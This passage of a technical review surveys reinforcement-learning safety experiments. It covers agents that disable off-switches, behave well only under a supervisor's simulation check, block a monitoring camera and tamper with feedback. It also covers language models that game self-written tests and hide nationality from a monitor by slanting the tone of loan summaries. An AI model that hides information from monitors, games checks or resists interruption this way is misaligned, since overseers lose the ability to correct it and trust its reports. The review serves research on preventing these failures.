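The whisky-and-gold grid produced a similar split, although its reward has no flaw. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a gold coin and 5 more if it drinks a flask of whisky on the way, but drinking makes 90 percent of its later moves random. Leike and colleagues ran Rainbow both with its usual Q-learning target and with Sarsa's. The Sarsa version learned to walk around the whisky, while the Q-learning version drank it and scored lower. Only the update rule changed between these runs, so this is the cleanest comparison in the paper.

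The length of the return also mattered. Leike and colleagues set Rainbow to one-step returns because with three-step returns it quickly learned to avoid the whisky. A three-step return includes rewards from some of the drunken wandering, whereas the one-step target assumes the agent makes the best available move next. Changing the number of steps normally changes only how values are estimated, but here it changed the behavior because the agent's actual moves differed from those Q-learning assumes.

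Some differences between the agents had nothing to do with credit assignment. In the friend-or-foe grid, an opponent hides a reward in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent to avoid, so the agent must be unpredictable. A2C learned a random policy and did almost as well as possible. Rainbow learned to walk into a wall until its random exploration pushed it left or right, which stopped working as that exploration fell to 1 percent. A gap between A2C and Rainbow is therefore weak evidence about credit assignment unless theory also predicts it.

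### Why Q-learning ignored the interruptions

Theory predicted the off-switch result. A year earlier, Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* had described a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The rewards are correct, but the shutdowns reduce the reward the robot gets from working outside, so it may learn to stay indoors.

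Their solution was to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than an event in the environment. They call a policy safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, the agent eventually learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. They proved that tabular Q-learning has this property and Sarsa does not. The proof for Q-learning allows interruptions to become almost certain over time, but not so quickly that the agent stops exploring.

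Their counterexample for Sarsa uses γ = 0.5. One action gives a reward of 1 per step but leads to a state where a supervisor may force the agent to take a move that earns no reward. The alternative gives 0.9 per step and never leads there. Without interruptions, the first action is worth 2 and the alternative 1.8. If the supervisor intervenes at least half the time, the first action is worth at most 1.75. Q-learning still learns to take the first action because its target leaves out the forced moves. Sarsa's target includes them, so Sarsa learns to take the alternative, which avoids the supervisor.

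Orseau and Armstrong also found a simple fix, which they call Safe Sarsa. It draws the next action in the update target from the agent's own policy, regardless of what the supervisor made the agent do. They left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can be fixed as easily.

These results seemed to divide learners by where their data come from. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to several agents and calls off-policy algorithms good candidates for it. Leike and colleagues explained both the off-switch and the whisky results by saying that off-policy learners ignore changes to their actions, while on-policy learners adapt to them.

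### Four objectives that usually agree

Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this explanation fails. They added to the standard model of an environment the probability P(a | π, s) that action *a* is carried out in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. This equals π(a | s) unless something interferes, such as a supervisor's override, a damaged motor or a flask of whisky. They call the extended model a modified-action Markov decision process. Because P can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent act.

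An agent could respond to such interference by steering toward states where interventions are weaker, as A2C did by pressing the button. Langlois and Everitt call a reason to do this an adversarial state incentive. The agent could also shape its policy so that it never triggers an intervention, for example by looking harmless under inspection. They call a reason to do that an adversarial policy incentive. An agent's incentives depend on the objective that its learning rule satisfies in the limit.

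Reward maximization selects the policy with the highest return that the agent really receives:

maximize over π: E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with each action drawn from P(a | π, s)

Evolution strategies, which some researchers now use to train language models, work this way. They try many variations of a policy and move toward those with the highest total reward. This objective favors anything that defeats an intervention and raises total reward, so it creates both incentives.

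Bellman optimality is the condition that Q-learning tries to satisfy:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, ·)]

R(s, a) is the expected reward when action *a* is actually carried out. P does not appear in the equation, so its solution is the best policy for a world without interventions, and it creates neither incentive.

Sarsa's equation contains the next action, a′, and here the model forces a choice. The virtual policy value draws a′ from the agent's own policy:

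Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π(· | s′)

If the agent picks the highest-valued action in each state, this also leads to the best policy for a world without interventions, so again the agent has neither incentive. Safe Sarsa is based on this principle, and Langlois and Everitt call their version Virtual Sarsa.

The empirical policy value draws a′ from the actions that really happen:

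Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from P(· | π, s′)

This is ordinary Sarsa, which the paper calls Empirical Sarsa. It accounts for later interventions but values the current action as if nobody will override it. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid states where a supervisor will step in, but no reason to disguise its policy. The equations sometimes have no solution. When a solution exists, the tabular algorithm converges to it under the usual conditions on exploration and step sizes.

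In an ordinary environment, all four objectives lead to an optimal policy for the same reward, and the learning rules look like different estimators of one quantity. When something alters the agent's actions, the rules optimize different objectives, and more training won't remove the difference.

For the value-based rules, this split depends on which next action enters the target. It doesn't match the divide between on-policy and off-policy methods. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, which is off-policy, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies can end up with different policies even though both are on-policy.

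### A supervisor who runs a simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the predictions in an environment with a flawed reward and imperfect oversight. The agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and a tenth of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before a real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

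Each learner's 100 training runs all ended in the same policy. The average rewards in the table follow from the payoffs and the one-in-ten swap.

| Learner | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit (aborted) | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit (aborted) | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit (aborted) | 0.6 |
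| Evolution strategy | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose the real task and completed it as intended would average 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the real task, and the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical Sarsa learned to avoid being stopped by choosing the simulation, which was not monitored. The evolution strategy behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task, but it needed orders of magnitude more training to learn to do so.

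Every learner tried to exploit the flaw in the real task, so none of the rules made the reward safer. The learners differed only in how they responded to the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable here, despite their low scores, because their attempts to exploit the faulty reward make the flaw obvious.

They also reran the off-switch grid and a smaller whisky grid. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. The main text reports 15 runs per learner, but the appendix reports 10, and the final policies agreed across all 10. During training, however, individual Virtual Sarsa runs on the off-switch grid moved back and forth between strategies, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

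### Ignoring a supervisor means ignoring damage

A learner would need to distinguish damage from supervision to avoid the whisky and also leave the switch alone, and none of the four objectives can do this. Q-learning treats both a supervisor's override and the effects of the whisky as a difference between the action the agent would choose and the action that occurs, and it ignores that difference. A robot trained with Q-learning would accept being stopped, but it could also walk into situations that wreck its motors, because it values those situations as if the motors will keep working.

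The designer can sometimes control which kinds of interference the agent learns to avoid by choosing which action to record. Suppose the agent proposes going left and an interruption forces it up. If the update credits "up", Q-learning ignores the interruption. If the update credits "left", Q-learning treats the interruption as part of the environment, where going left sometimes leaves the agent stuck, and learns to avoid being interrupted. Leike and colleagues had to modify Rainbow to record the executed action, and its indifference to the off-switch depended on this change. A designer could record executed actions for a supervisor's overrides and proposed actions for damage. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the interference depends on the agent's choice in the current state. It would not work for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

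Engineers often choose which action to record for reasons unrelated to oversight. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of methods that replace unsafe actions with safe ones, suggests that recording the proposed action should benefit on-policy learners and that recording the safe one may suit off-policy learners better. A team that picks whichever option trains faster could unknowingly change how its agent responds to oversight.

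Policy-gradient methods don't match any of the four objectives exactly. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that when a supervisor fully overrides an action, that step contributes nothing to the policy's gradient. Earlier steps still contribute, and their returns include any reward lost because of the override. This could explain how A2C learned to press the button, since the press comes before the interruption.

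REINFORCE gave a stranger result in another of Langlois and Everitt's tests. The agent had three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and the environment tended to carry out the actions that the policy was least likely to choose. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to favor the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the best and middle actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behavior to future work. This gap matters because PPO and GRPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, are policy-gradient methods like REINFORCE.

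Changing the reward instead of the learning rule can also stop agents from resisting shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes gridworld agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained with a reward designed to remove any preference between longer and shorter episodes. The agents became nearly neutral about episode length while remaining useful within each episode. Their reward was designed to produce this neutrality, whereas Q-learning's indifference is a side effect of its update.

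### Language models in the same grids

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026), Çağatan and Zhao converted the nine gridworlds to text and gave them to language models without explaining the goals. They first tested four existing models. In the absent-supervisor grid, GPT-5-mini averaged a proxy return of 28.1 and a true return of 13.4. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini fell into the two-cell loop, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. The same Qwen model scored well on the off-switch grid, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect. These models had different and mostly undisclosed training, so the results don't show how the learning rule affects behavior.

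Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the grids. They used GRPO, which runs several episodes from the same start and credits every action in an episode according to how that episode's total reward compares with the others. Before training, the models scored near the minimum on all four grids. After training, two of three runs at 7 billion parameters reached a proxy return of about 25 and a true return of about 10 in the absent-supervisor grid. At 14 billion, the returns were about 40 and 25, though those runs stopped before fully converging. In the boat race, models of both sizes looped over one arrow, earning a proxy return of about 22 while making almost no progress around the track.

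To test whether coarse credit was to blame, they compared GRPO with GiGPO, which also compares actions that different episodes took from the same state. *State2State* (2026) gives the advantage that GiGPO assigns to an action as

A = Aᴱ + ωAˢ

where Aᴱ compares whole episodes, Aˢ compares actions taken from the same state, and ω sets the weight of the second term. The learning curves had the same shape under both methods. Çağatan and Zhao concluded that credit assignment was not the main problem, because the models never tried the safe route and finer credit had nothing to work with.

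The comparison is too narrow to answer the question. GiGPO keeps GRPO's whole-episode term and adds to it, and as *TAPO* (2026) notes, methods in this family don't use a separate value model. Neither method bootstraps, so the comparison doesn't test TD learning against full returns. It also covered only two grids, and one of them, island navigation, has a correct reward. Models failed there because they mistook water for the goal, and drowning quickly lost them fewer points than wandering.

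Better credit assignment probably wouldn't help much in the absent-supervisor grid, because the best policy under the proxy is to take the shortcut when the supervisor is absent. The 14-billion-parameter result suggests that stronger training leads toward that policy. An agent that always took the shortcut could average at most 35, because the penalty of 30 applies in half the episodes. The model's return was about 40, so it must often have gone the long way when the supervisor was present, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it never found the safe route.

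The boat race has a similar problem. Leike and colleagues designed the grid so that completing laps and looping yield the same reward, although Çağatan and Zhao call completing laps the globally optimal policy. In the shorter 50-step episodes of the 2026 study, Qwen3-235B-Thinking's laps earned a proxy return of 24, barely more than the trained models got from looping. Even perfect credit assignment would therefore do little to move a model from looping to laps. Çağatan and Zhao did not train any model on the off-switch environment, where the 2017 agents had behaved differently from one another.

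## Experiments that limit how far back credit travels

In the gridworlds, changing the learning rule rarely stopped an agent from exploiting a flawed reward. Other experiments keep the learning rule but cut credit off early, so an action gets no credit for rewards that arrive after the cutoff. An agent trained this way has no reason to set up an exploit that is rewarded only after the cutoff. It also has no reason to do useful preparatory work, so the designer has to supply the foresight another way.

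Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built a training method on this idea, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*). The agent learns to maximize only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful that step will be later. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking even when nobody can recognize the hack.

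### How approval replaces later rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximizes

r(s, a) + E[γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …]

MONA drops everything after the first term and adds an approval:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, and the estimate can involve any amount of research. But it must not depend on what the action actually leads to.

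This sum looks like the one-step TD target, r + γV(s′), but TD learns V from later rewards, so once an exploit earns reward, its value spreads back to earlier steps. The overseer's approval does not depend on whether the exploit earns reward. In the earlier fork at γ = 0.95, the one-step TD learner eventually switched from the honest route to the exploit. A MONA agent whose overseer prefers the honest route's first move will not switch, however long it trains.

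The wrong kind of approval can still lead the agent into the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA returns an optimal policy if the approval equals the value of acting optimally from the next state onward, which they say shows that MONA can in principle solve any task. But if the overseer computes those values from a flawed reward, the optimal policy may be the exploit, as it is in the fork. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that if the approval equals an expert's value function, the agent will earn at least as much as the expert, so MONA can improve on imitation.

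Their main theoretical result uses a causal influence diagram to show what an agent has a reason to influence. The diagram is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and its nodes include the agent's decisions and its utilities, the quantities it maximizes. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that variable to a utility. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the current state and, through it, all later states. Every state leads to a reward that the agent maximizes, so the agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. Under MONA, the only utilities are the current reward and the current approval. Later states lead to neither, so the agent has no control incentive over them.

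The agent keeps an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a bad action look promising to a human rater. The theorem covers only the incentives that training creates. A model might still carry out a multi-step hack if each step happened to look good to the overseer, or if it picked up a goal from some other part of its training.

### Tests that the model writes for itself

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same supervision. In the two environments with language models, they collected complete episodes and, for MONA, split them into single-step episodes before updating the policy. The rewards were identical, and the methods differed only in whether the first step could receive credit for the second step's reward.

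In one of these environments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved each Python problem in two steps, first writing ten test cases and then writing code to pass them. Another instance of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The true reward came from ten to twenty held-out tests per problem. The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and ran each method with ten random seeds.

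After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and then submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it switched to functions that returned a constant. The MONA model submitted a function that sorted the list. The ordinarily trained model earned more proxy reward than the MONA model but did worse on the held-out tests.

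An invented example shows how credit produced this result. Suppose broad tests and repeated trivial tests both get a rating of 0.9, and the model's code passes 60 percent of the broad tests and all of the trivial ones. The ratings count for a tenth as much as the code's score. If we ignore discounting and the length penalty, ordinary training credits the broad tests with 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 and the trivial tests with 0.09 + 1 = 1.09. MONA credits both with 0.09. MONA therefore gives the model no reason to narrow or broaden its tests, so their breadth had to come from habits the model already had.

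Exploration does not explain the difference, since the models tried the exploit under both methods. The setup was somewhat artificial, though. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers made room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They believe this affected exploration in subtle ways. Without that instruction, the model still learned the exploit under ordinary training but learned nothing new under MONA.

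### A hidden message in a loan summary

The other language-model environment tested whether a model would learn to hide information from a monitor. Gemini 1.5 Flash read a loan application and wrote a summary without mentioning the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The monitor, also a Gemini model, penalized any reference to nationality, even an indirect one.

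The researchers built the data so that the correct label was "accept" for every Welsh applicant and "reject" for every English applicant, while income and expenses predicted the label only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The researchers wanted the model to ignore nationality, which would limit its average reward to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Over five random seeds, MONA scored about 0.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored much higher, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize under either method. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary model's reward dropped sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. The ordinary model conveyed nationality through tone. In one pair of applications, a Welsh woman and an English woman each earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The model described the Welsh applicant's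 debt-to-income ratio as very low in her summary, but warned in the English applicant's that she had little disposable income.

The researchers also tested whether this exploit required two coordinated steps by having an untrained copy of Gemini make the decisions from the trained model's summaries. Early in training, the copy earned nearly as much as the trained model, so a slanted summary was enough to sway a reader that had never learned the code. By the end, about half of the trained model's reward depended on making the decision itself, because it had learned both to write a better code and to read it.

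In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded Gemini for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it and conveyed it through tone instead. The researchers suspect that Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and so rarely tried stating it directly. The horizon length determined whether training encouraged the model to pass on the information, but the model's earlier training probably shaped how it did so.

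### A sweep over horizons

Two-step episodes can show only whether credit crosses one boundary. For longer horizons, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four gridworld based on an idea by Stuart Armstrong. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should get only one reward. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The true reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for each further box. Ignoring the step penalty, the exploit earns 2 under the proxy reward and 0 under the true reward.

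The researchers ran value iteration for a chosen number of backward steps. One step gives MONA, and the full length of the episode gives ordinary optimization. In between, the agent counts the next few rewards in full and then relies on approval, much as an *n*-step return relies on a learned value. They computed the approval from a policy that was optimal for the true reward, then added varying amounts of random noise.

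With accurate approval and a horizon of one, the agent pushed a single box into the hole. As the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera. Noisier approval made short-horizon agents fail at the task more often, so they needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with very noisy approval, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval.

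In another version of the experiment, with four semi-translucent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the exploit required, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. This is the most direct evidence that a long horizon causes multi-step hacking, because the researchers varied the horizon and the length of the exploit separately. A designer could also use this result to choose a safe horizon for a planner, but would have to guess the length of exploits that nobody has found yet.

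They then replaced value iteration with PPO and averaged ten trials. Ordinary PPO learned to block the camera, and PPO with MONA learned to push in one box. They also started PPO from a policy that always hacked, and MONA removed the hacking in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behavior from scratch. In this test, then, the short horizon did not work merely by keeping the agent from discovering the exploit.

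A longer horizon doesn't always lead to more reward or more hacking. Farquhar and colleagues built a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. An agent can also find a long exploit by chance if the preparation is rewarded within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues therefore could not prove that a given horizon rules out a given class of hacks.

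There is much less evidence from language models on longer tasks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the remedies for hacking by language-model agents and argues that rewarding only the final state of a long task leaves the earlier steps unconstrained. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that exploitation may become more pronounced over longer sequences of actions, but leaves multi-turn training to future work.

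Farquhar and colleagues also report an experiment in which the horizon made no difference. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each valued the item more than its rival in half of them. The researchers expected agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to discover this pattern and take turns winning at very low prices. The agents did try this, and some signaled their limits through the size of their opening bids. Although the long horizon gave them a reason to collude, they did not learn to do so reliably and settled on competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents over long episodes.

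### Where MONA stops working

A short horizon does not prevent an exploit that fits into a single step. In the coding environment, the model could skip the trivial tests and write code that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer. MONA does not change the incentive to do this, and it would not stop a chatbot from flattering users to get a better rating for each reply. The designer therefore has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. As models become more capable, they may be able to do more harm in one step, and it isn't clear how small a step would have to be.

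MONA can also fail if the approval depends on outcomes. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues computed approval by passing each summary to a frozen copy of the model and using the reward for its decision. The agent was still optimizing a single step, but because its approval now included the later reward, it quickly learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy would use nationality without any explicit mention. Basing approval on a prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. In the extreme case, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and passes it back as approval has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

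Scoring individual steps does not by itself limit how far back credit travels. Ordinary training adds the scores together and credits earlier steps with later scores, so a process reward model can give frequent feedback without removing the incentive for multi-step hacks. In the coding and loan environments, the models given ordinary training received a reward after each step and still hacked.

An agent trained with MONA won't learn good plans that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. An overseer would probably have disapproved of its 37th move in the second game, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They meant MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. In 2025, they did not recommend it for the systems of the time, whose hacks developers could usually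 detect and fix.

### How much does the approval have to know?

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task correctly, and a real overseer would not have such a policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined what happens when the approval is learned instead.

Heath began with the DeepMind team's released results, in which ordinary PPO hacked the reward in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the agent hacked the reward in 0 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. Heath did not rerun the full PPO training, so these figures are not an independent replication, but Heath did rerun the version with value iteration. According to Heath, the ordinary PPO agent optimized the environment's reward while the MONA agent learned from approval, so the two PPO setups may have differed in more than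 the horizon.

For the new experiments, Heath trained two classifiers on recorded behavior, one to predict the probability of the intended behavior and the other to predict the probability of hacking. The reward was the difference between the two probabilities. The best agent trained this way showed no hacking, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time and mostly failed to do the task.

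An agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little chance to exploit the camera, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety, as Heath also points out. The new runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 PPO steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most used one random seed. With more training, the agents might have learned the task, the exploit or both. The classifiers also had examples of hacking to learn from. MONA is meant for cases in which the overseer can't recognize the hack, which these experiments did not test.

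### Long-term behavior with a discount factor of zero

MONA assumes that an agent trained only on immediate rewards will ignore the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had already shown in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that this assumption can fail even when the discount factor γ is 0. They tested it with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action.

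| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns ½ more on the current step than cooperating, regardless of the agent's previous action, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. With γ = 0, the agent should defect. If it mostly cooperates, it is pursuing a long-term incentive that its designer meant to exclude. Cooperation here stands for any sacrifice of present reward to change future conditions, which can be harmful, as when a recommendation system shifts its users' tastes to make them easier to predict.

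Agents trained with REINFORCE and γ = 0 almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each one still learned only from immediate rewards.

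Part of the explanation is that selection works over a longer period than learning. An agent that has been cooperating starts each step with the benefit of its earlier cooperation. A lone defector among cooperators gains ½ once and then gets −½ per step while the others get 0, so selection soon marks it for replacement. To isolate the effect of a longer period, one experiment replaced population-based training with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximized total reward over several steps. The agents again learned to cooperate, but only when that total covered more than one step.

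Q-learning with γ = 0 could fail even without an outer layer, because of a misleading correlation. The agent could not observe its previous action, so it kept one reward estimate for defecting and one for cooperating. If both previous actions were equally common, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But the agent tended to repeat its actions, so most of its defections followed other defections and earned −½, while most of its cooperation followed cooperation and earned 0. Whenever defecting began to look better, the agent defected several times in a row, and the poor rewards lowered its estimate for defecting again.

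In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, and both estimates stayed near −0.07. The behavior persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps. It appeared only when the agent began in the state that follows cooperation, with one artificial memory of an unrewarding defection. Without this setup, the agent always learned to defect, so the result shows only that the failure is possible.

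Bootstrapping did not cause this failure, because with γ = 0 the Q-learning target is just the immediate reward. A Monte Carlo learner that averaged the same rewards would make the same mistake. The failure required the hidden state, since an agent that could see its previous action would find that defecting gave a higher reward in both rows of the table.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which agents move through several copies of the environment, changing places at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever agent arrives next. In every run, this kept Q-learning from mostly cooperating, and it brought population-based training close to the behavior of ordinary REINFORCE. In the worst case, a population of ten with replacement after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

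Context swapping worked less well in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed both users' interests and who kept using the service. Population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users more. Krueger and colleagues compared systems at equal accuracy, which is close to the matched comparison that a fair test of credit assignment needs. Systems trained with population-based training changed their users more than ordinary ones did when accuracy was above 60 percent, and less when it was below. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes. The researchers think it is unsuitable here because the copies of the service become different over time, so an agent moves between users who need different recommendations.

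### Separating the feedback from the action

An agent with a short horizon can still tamper with its feedback if one action is enough. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) asked whether myopic approval prevents such tampering or whether the feedback must also be about an action other than the one the agent takes.

Suppose an action can press a button that adds 10 to whatever score the overseer gives. An agent that always receives feedback on the action it has just taken will learn to press the button. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, *a*, and asks the overseer about the other, *k*. The policy-gradient update then changes only the probability of *k*:

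θ ← θ + α(δ + c)∇ ln π(k | s, θ)

Here δ is the overseer's real opinion of *k*, and *c* is the distortion caused by *a*. On average, the distortion contributes

E[c] × E[∇ ln π(k | s, θ)] = 0

The two factors separate because the agent drew *a* and *k* independently. The second factor is always zero, which is also why subtracting a baseline does not change the average policy-gradient update. If *k* and *a* were the same action, the factors would not separate and the update would favor the button.

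The proof assumes that tampering shifts the feedback for every possible query by the same amount. The proof would fail if an action made the overseer approve of that action in particular, for example by including a persuasive argument for itself. The method also needs an overseer who can judge actions that the agent never carried out.

To test the method, Uesato and colleagues used a simulated three-dimensional world in which the distance between two blocks encodes the feedback an agent receives, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing the blocks. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and then opens a door to a large one worth 10. An agent previously trained on secure rewards supplied the approval, and it did not penalize tampering.

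| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Myopic approval removed most of the tampering, and decoupling removed much of the rest. The agents trained on ordinary approval collected apples and tampered only when they came across the blocks on the way. An agent with nothing to gain from tampering still disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes (last row), so decoupled policy gradients did as well as could be expected. Most results are averages over two seeds, with 5,000 test episodes.

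The drop from 78 percent cannot be attributed to the horizon alone, because the researchers also replaced rewards with approval. They tried giving an ordinary agent a penalty from a network trained to recognize tampering, but this was not an effective substitute for either change. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84 percent of episodes, often without setting off the detector.

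In another task, where agents collected some objects and avoided others, tampering fell from 68 percent under ordinary training to 1 percent under either form of plain approval, and decoupling brought no further improvement. But the approval in this task came from an agent trained to avoid tampering, so it may have steered the learners away from the blocks. Whether myopia is enough appears to depend on how often a chance to tamper lies on the path to the goal, and on what the overseer knows.

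### When the learning rule still matters

Decoupled Q-learning needed an extra correction that policy gradients did not. Uesato and colleagues show why with a two-action example. The overseer gives the good action 1 and the bad action 0, but taking the bad action adds 10 to all feedback. While the agent favors the bad action, it mostly takes that action and mostly asks for feedback on it, so feedback on the bad action usually includes the bonus. While the agent favors the good action, feedback on the good action usually doesn't include the bonus. Averaged over training, the bad action gets higher feedback, even though the good action has the higher expected score at any given moment. The same kind of correlation caused errors in Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma.

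The remedy is to make larger updates for actions the agent is less likely to ask about. Oliviers and Vinnicombe used a similar adjustment to make Monte Carlo control converge. Corrected Q-learning favored the good action at least 80 percent of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 without the correction and none with ordinary approval. Policy gradients succeeded in 95 runs with decoupling and none without it. A policy-gradient update compares actions under the current policy, so changes in behavior over time do not bias its average direction.

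The correction changes only the size of the updates, not the feedback or the horizon, yet it determined whether the agent learned to tamper. The choice of estimator can matter a great deal when the agent's own behavior contaminates its data. The estimators here differ in how they average immediate feedback, though, not in whether they use TD learning or Monte Carlo returns. When γ is 0, every target from one-step TD to the full return reduces to the immediate reward, so Uesato and colleagues ignored PPO's λ setting, which normally controls the balance between TD and Monte Carlo.

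MONA with a horizon of one step also changes the training objective, so its success does not show that a method that passes credit back slowly would be safer. In Camera Dropbox, value iteration bootstraps from one step to the next and PPO learns from sampled episodes, yet both learned to block the camera at the full horizon and neither did so under MONA. To compare TD learning with Monte Carlo returns there, researchers would have to train PPO with λ = 0 and λ = 1, keeping the full horizon, the reward and γ fixed, and check whether any gap in hacking closes as training continues. None of these studies included that experiment.

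## Experiments on learned value functions trained with wrong rewards

An agent that bootstraps learns partly from its own value estimates, so it can exploit errors in those estimates as well as flaws in the reward.

### How noise turns into value

Suppose a state offers two actions, both truly worth 0. The agent's estimate for each is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the other. The higher estimate is +1 in three of the four equally likely cases and −1 in the fourth, so its average is

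¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.5

Each estimate is right on average, but the maximum is too high. With ten such actions, its average would be 0.998.

Q-learning uses this maximum in the target for the preceding state. With γ = 0.9 and no reward on the way, that target is 0.45 too high on average. If the preceding state also has two actions with fresh errors, its maximum is 0.95 too high on average, and the maximum one state further back is 1.355 too high. Along a long route the excess approaches 5, although no action on the route is worth more than 0. An agent with these values could pass up a real reward of 4 to start on a worthless route.

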